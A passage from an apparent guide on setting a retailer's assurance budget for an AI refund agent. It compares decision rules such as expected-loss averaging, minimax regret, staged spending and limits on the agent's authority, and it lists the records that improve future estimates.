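The most familiar rule is to average over the ranges. Suppose the retailer gives the $0.2 million case a 20% chance, the $2 million case 75% and the $20 million case 5%. Its average expected loss is $2.54 million, and with α at 1 per $100,000 its best budget is $404,000. Anderson and Zachary show that minimising average regret gives the same budget, because average regret differs from average total cost only by an amount that the budget can't affect.

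Another rule, minimax regret, picks the budget whose largest possible regret is smallest, without using the probabilities. Here that is $678,000, where the regret is $521,000 whether the expected loss turns out to be $0.2 million or $20 million. Public bodies like this rule because they don't have to defend a probability. It also avoids a flaw in preparing only for the worst case. If one scenario is terrible whatever the budget, a tiny improvement in that scenario determines the choice of budget.

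The third rule caps the chance of a ruinous loss. Suppose the retailer could not survive the $50 million fault in the underlying model, and its board will accept at most a 1-in-500 chance of that fault each year. The chance is 1 in 50 with no spending and about 1 in 220 with spending of $347,000. The retailer would have to spend $900,000 to reduce it to 1 in 500.

| Rule | Budget |
|---|---|
| Likely figures only | $347,000 |
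| Average, with a 5% chance of the $20m case | $404,000 |
| Smallest largest regret | $678,000 |
| At most a 1-in-500 chance of the $50m loss | $900,000 |

The first two of these rules disagree because the very bad case is possible but unlikely. If the retailer gave the three cases probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, averaging would also produce $678,000. Using minimax regret therefore amounts to giving the $20 million case a one-in-four chance, which is too cautious for a retailer that believes the chance is one in twenty.

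The rule's answer also depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Anderson and Zachary prove that when the decision is a single number and the cost curves are well behaved, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer. In 2015 Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret to decide how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, but the two most extreme determined the figure of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme.

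The same thing happens to the retailer when α is also uncertain. If all nine combinations in the table of best budgets are treated as possible, the minimax-regret budget rises from $678,000 to $1.54 million. That budget depends on only two of the combinations, a very large loss with protection that barely works and a small loss with protection that works very well. Under the averaging rule, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25% for the three values of α, the budget falls slightly, from $404,000 to $357,000.

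Minimax regret is also open to manipulation. Suppose the retailer is choosing between a $600,000 programme and a $1.8 million one, with an expected loss of either $0.2 million or $20 million. The largest regrets are $605,000 and $1.18 million, so it picks the cheaper programme. Now a supplier offers a third programme for $1.9 million and promises that it will remove the risk completely. If the retailer assumes the promise is true, the largest regret for the $600,000 programme rises to $1.56 million, while the figure for the $1.8 million programme stays at $1.18 million and the figure for the new one is $1.27 million. The retailer therefore switches to the $1.8 million programme because of the supplier's offer, even though it doesn't choose the new programme.

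*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes another approach, stress-testing a plan against many possible futures instead of trying to predict one. The retailer can do this on a small scale by asking when a budget of $350,000 would be a bad mistake. With α at 1, the budget's regret would exceed $500,000 a year only if the true expected loss were above about $8.5 million, more than four times the likely figure. People who know the agent can debate whether a loss that large is believable more easily than they can agree on a probability.

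Averaging is probably the best default, because it uses everything the retailer believes. It isn't enough where a loss could ruin the company. *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* (2024) likewise concludes that maximising expected net benefit is not enough for a sound decision. But spending more on assurance may be a poor way to meet the cap on ruinous losses. The $900,000 figure is based on the doubtful assumption that the retailer's spending reduces the risk from a fault in somebody else's model as fast as it reduces the risk from ordinary errors.

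A limit on how many orders the agent may change in a day is more reliable, and in the earlier example it halved the cost of that fault. If the retailer can survive a $25 million loss, the likely version of the fault no longer threatens it. The $100 million version still might, which is a reason to set the limit lower. The limit also reduces the average expected loss to about $1.86 million and the best budget to $331,000. The retailer can then settle on $350,000, divided as before between monitoring, red-teaming and testing. If it also counts all the harm to outsiders, it should spend considerably more.

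### Waiting and spending in stages

The retailer doesn't have to commit the whole $350,000 in January. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) treat the chance to postpone an investment as a real option, a right to invest later that has its own value. That value rises with uncertainty and with how hard the money would be to recover.

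In their example, a firm can hire security consultants for a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the firm will know which. Hiring them at once gains $440,000 on average over the year. If the firm waits a month, it hires them only if the saving is $200,000 a month. It then gains 11 × $200,000 − $1 million = $1.2 million half the time, or $600,000 on average, which is $160,000 more than if it hires them at once.

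A firm can use the experience that others in its industry share instead of waiting. If that experience predicts the saving with 85% accuracy, acting on the prediction is worth $646,000, which is more than waiting is worth. The prediction has to be at least 72% accurate to beat waiting.

Böhme and Moore (2010) make a related argument in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, where a defender faces 25 possible attacks and doesn't know which is cheapest to carry out, but the attacker does. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it. British banks had a similar experience after they introduced PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and online purchases faster than the banks had expected.

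In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender who faces moderate uncertainty and must buy all protection at the start buys 12 defences, suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds and earns a 31% return on the security spending. A defender who can add protection later starts with 9, suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds and earns 53%. With much greater uncertainty, the first defender buys nothing, while the second still starts with 7. Böhme and Moore conclude that spending little at first can be rational, and that some breaches are a side effect of a sensible strategy. They add that their model ignores costs to the public, which may justify intervention.

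Both arguments hold only if the loss from the first failure is small enough to bear. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. In the consultants' example, waiting costs at most one month of ordinary losses. But if that month were the retailer's busiest, and hiring the consultants at once would also remove a 1-in-300 chance of the $50 million fault, that protection would be worth about $167,000 and waiting would no longer pay. Neither argument applies to a failure that kills someone or bankrupts the firm, because there is no later round in which to use the lesson.

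Waiting is also a poor choice if the organisation wouldn't notice high losses. The firm considering consultants is certain to learn after a month whether its losses are high. If it had less than a 73% chance of noticing high losses in that month, it would do better to hire the consultants at once. The retailer's slow leak went unnoticed for six months, so the retailer would learn little from a quiet first quarter. Organisations should therefore start with monitoring, which makes waiting informative, and with limits on the agent's authority, which keep the first failure small.

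It is safer to delay the later purchases. The retailer's last two, a third $50,000 of monitoring and a second $50,000 of testing, together save about $127,000 a year and cost $100,000. Delaying them for three months would forfeit about $7,000 of net savings if the estimates are right. The retailer would also have three months of records to check whether the purchases are worthwhile.

Some work is better done before launch. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to secure engineering before release, treating this as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and raise the attacker's costs. Red-teaming a refund agent before customers can use it has much the same effect. However, *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) finds that an expected change of technology can reduce how much an organisation should spend now. If the retailer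 plans to replace its model in two months, it should put off writing test cases that suit only the old one.

How long purchases last also affects the timing. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) treats protection as a stock that wears out. It divides the expected loss in the formula by r + δ, the required rate of return plus the yearly rate of wear. If the retailer's assurance loses 40% of its value a year and the retailer requires a 10% return, the best stock is worth $532,000. The retailer would spend that once to build the stock and about $213,000 a year to maintain it. If everything wears out within a year and the required return is zero, the best budget is $347,000 every year, as before.

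The retailer should set its next review for three months after launch, when the records are in, and then review the budget yearly. Some events should reopen it sooner:

- The agent gets a new tool or a higher refund limit.
- The provider replaces the underlying model.
- The retailer, or another company that uses the same model, has a serious failure.
- An insurer excludes AI losses, or a new law sets a minimum.
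- New evidence pushes the estimated expected loss towards $8.5 million a year.
- The number of requests doubles.

The last event shows how much the choice of model matters. If the expected loss doubles and α stays the same, the Gordon–Loeb formula raises the budget by 53%. Choi's model doubles the budget, because each additional unit of deployment needs the same additional spending. Choi's model fits better where the firm has to buy new protection for each new use, and the Gordon–Loeb formula fits better where the same tests and alarms cover the extra traffic.

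### Common errors and how they show

A budget of exactly 37%, or a third, of the expected loss is a sign that somebody has treated the Gordon–Loeb ceiling as a target. For the retailer this wastes $181,000 a year. The opposite mistake is to reject any request above the ceiling as overspending, even where protection can only be bought in large units or attackers respond to defences. Applying Darapaneni and colleagues' limit for AI agents would lead to this mistake. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender facing attackers who respond to its defences may do best to spend up to the whole potential loss. Krutilla and colleagues note that the ceiling passes 100% of the organisation's own expected loss once outsiders stand to lose about 1.7 times as much as the organisation does. In the retailer's example they stand to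 lose twice as much.

A budget copied from a peer's ratio is easy to spot. The request gives a percentage of IT spending without describing any failure scenario, and the figure stays the same after an AI agent gains the ability to rewrite customers' orders.

Some teams report how many tests they ran instead of which decisions the tests changed. A typical report lists 10,000 cases and a 98% pass rate, but nobody can name a launch the team rescheduled, a permission it restricted or a fault it fixed as a result. The count then measures only how much testing the team did. Teams can avoid this by writing down, before each round of testing, what they will do if the agent fails.

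A year without a serious failure is a poor reason to cut the budget. Suppose the retailer again thinks its probability of failure without spending is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and it spends $347,000 and has no serious failure that year. The chance of that was 98% in the first case and 93% in the second, so its average estimate falls only from 20% to 19.8%, and the best budget falls by about $2,600. If the agent has not changed, cutting the budget by a quarter would therefore be a mistake. Moore describes a similar mistake among operators of power grids and pipelines, who keep connecting their control systems to the internet against standard advice, partly because few attacks on such systems have become public.

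### Records that improve next year's estimate

With its 20%, 75% and 5% chances, the retailer would save $139,000 a year on average if it knew the true expected loss before setting the budget. Knowing the true α would save about $28,000 if the expected loss is $2 million and the three values of α have chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. So the retailer should first improve its estimates of how often the agent fails and what each failure costs, even though α is probably harder to measure.

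These records would help most:

- **Volume and authority.** How many requests the agent handled each month, and what it was allowed to do at the time.
- **Failures and near misses.** When each one began, when somebody noticed, when it stopped and what it cost, including staff time and lost customers.
- **Random samples.** The error rate in a fixed number of live conversations each month, whether or not anyone complained.
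- **Spending.** Dated amounts for testing, red-teaming, monitoring and repairs, including the salaries of engineers in other departments and the cost of delayed launches.
- **Decisions.** What the retailer planned before each test, what the test found and what it did next.
- **The estimates themselves.** The ranges, the chances and the name of whoever supplied them.

People seldom keep the last of these, but they need it to find out whether their ranges were too narrow. *Investments in Information Security*, by Herath and Herath, includes such a check in its real-options model, a "Bayesian postaudit" that reviews an investment after the firm has made it. The retailer can do this on one page. If it expected between 20 and 60 wrong refunds in a monthly sample and found 140, it has to raise its estimate for the slow leak, and it should also be more doubtful of its estimates for the two scenarios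 it can't sample.

It also helps to ask more than one department for estimates. In a survey for Gordon and colleagues' report, chief financial officers were less optimistic than chief information officers about whether their firms could anticipate breaches and estimate what they would cost. If the retailer's finance director and its engineers write down their ranges separately, the retailer can start by examining the estimates on which they differ most.
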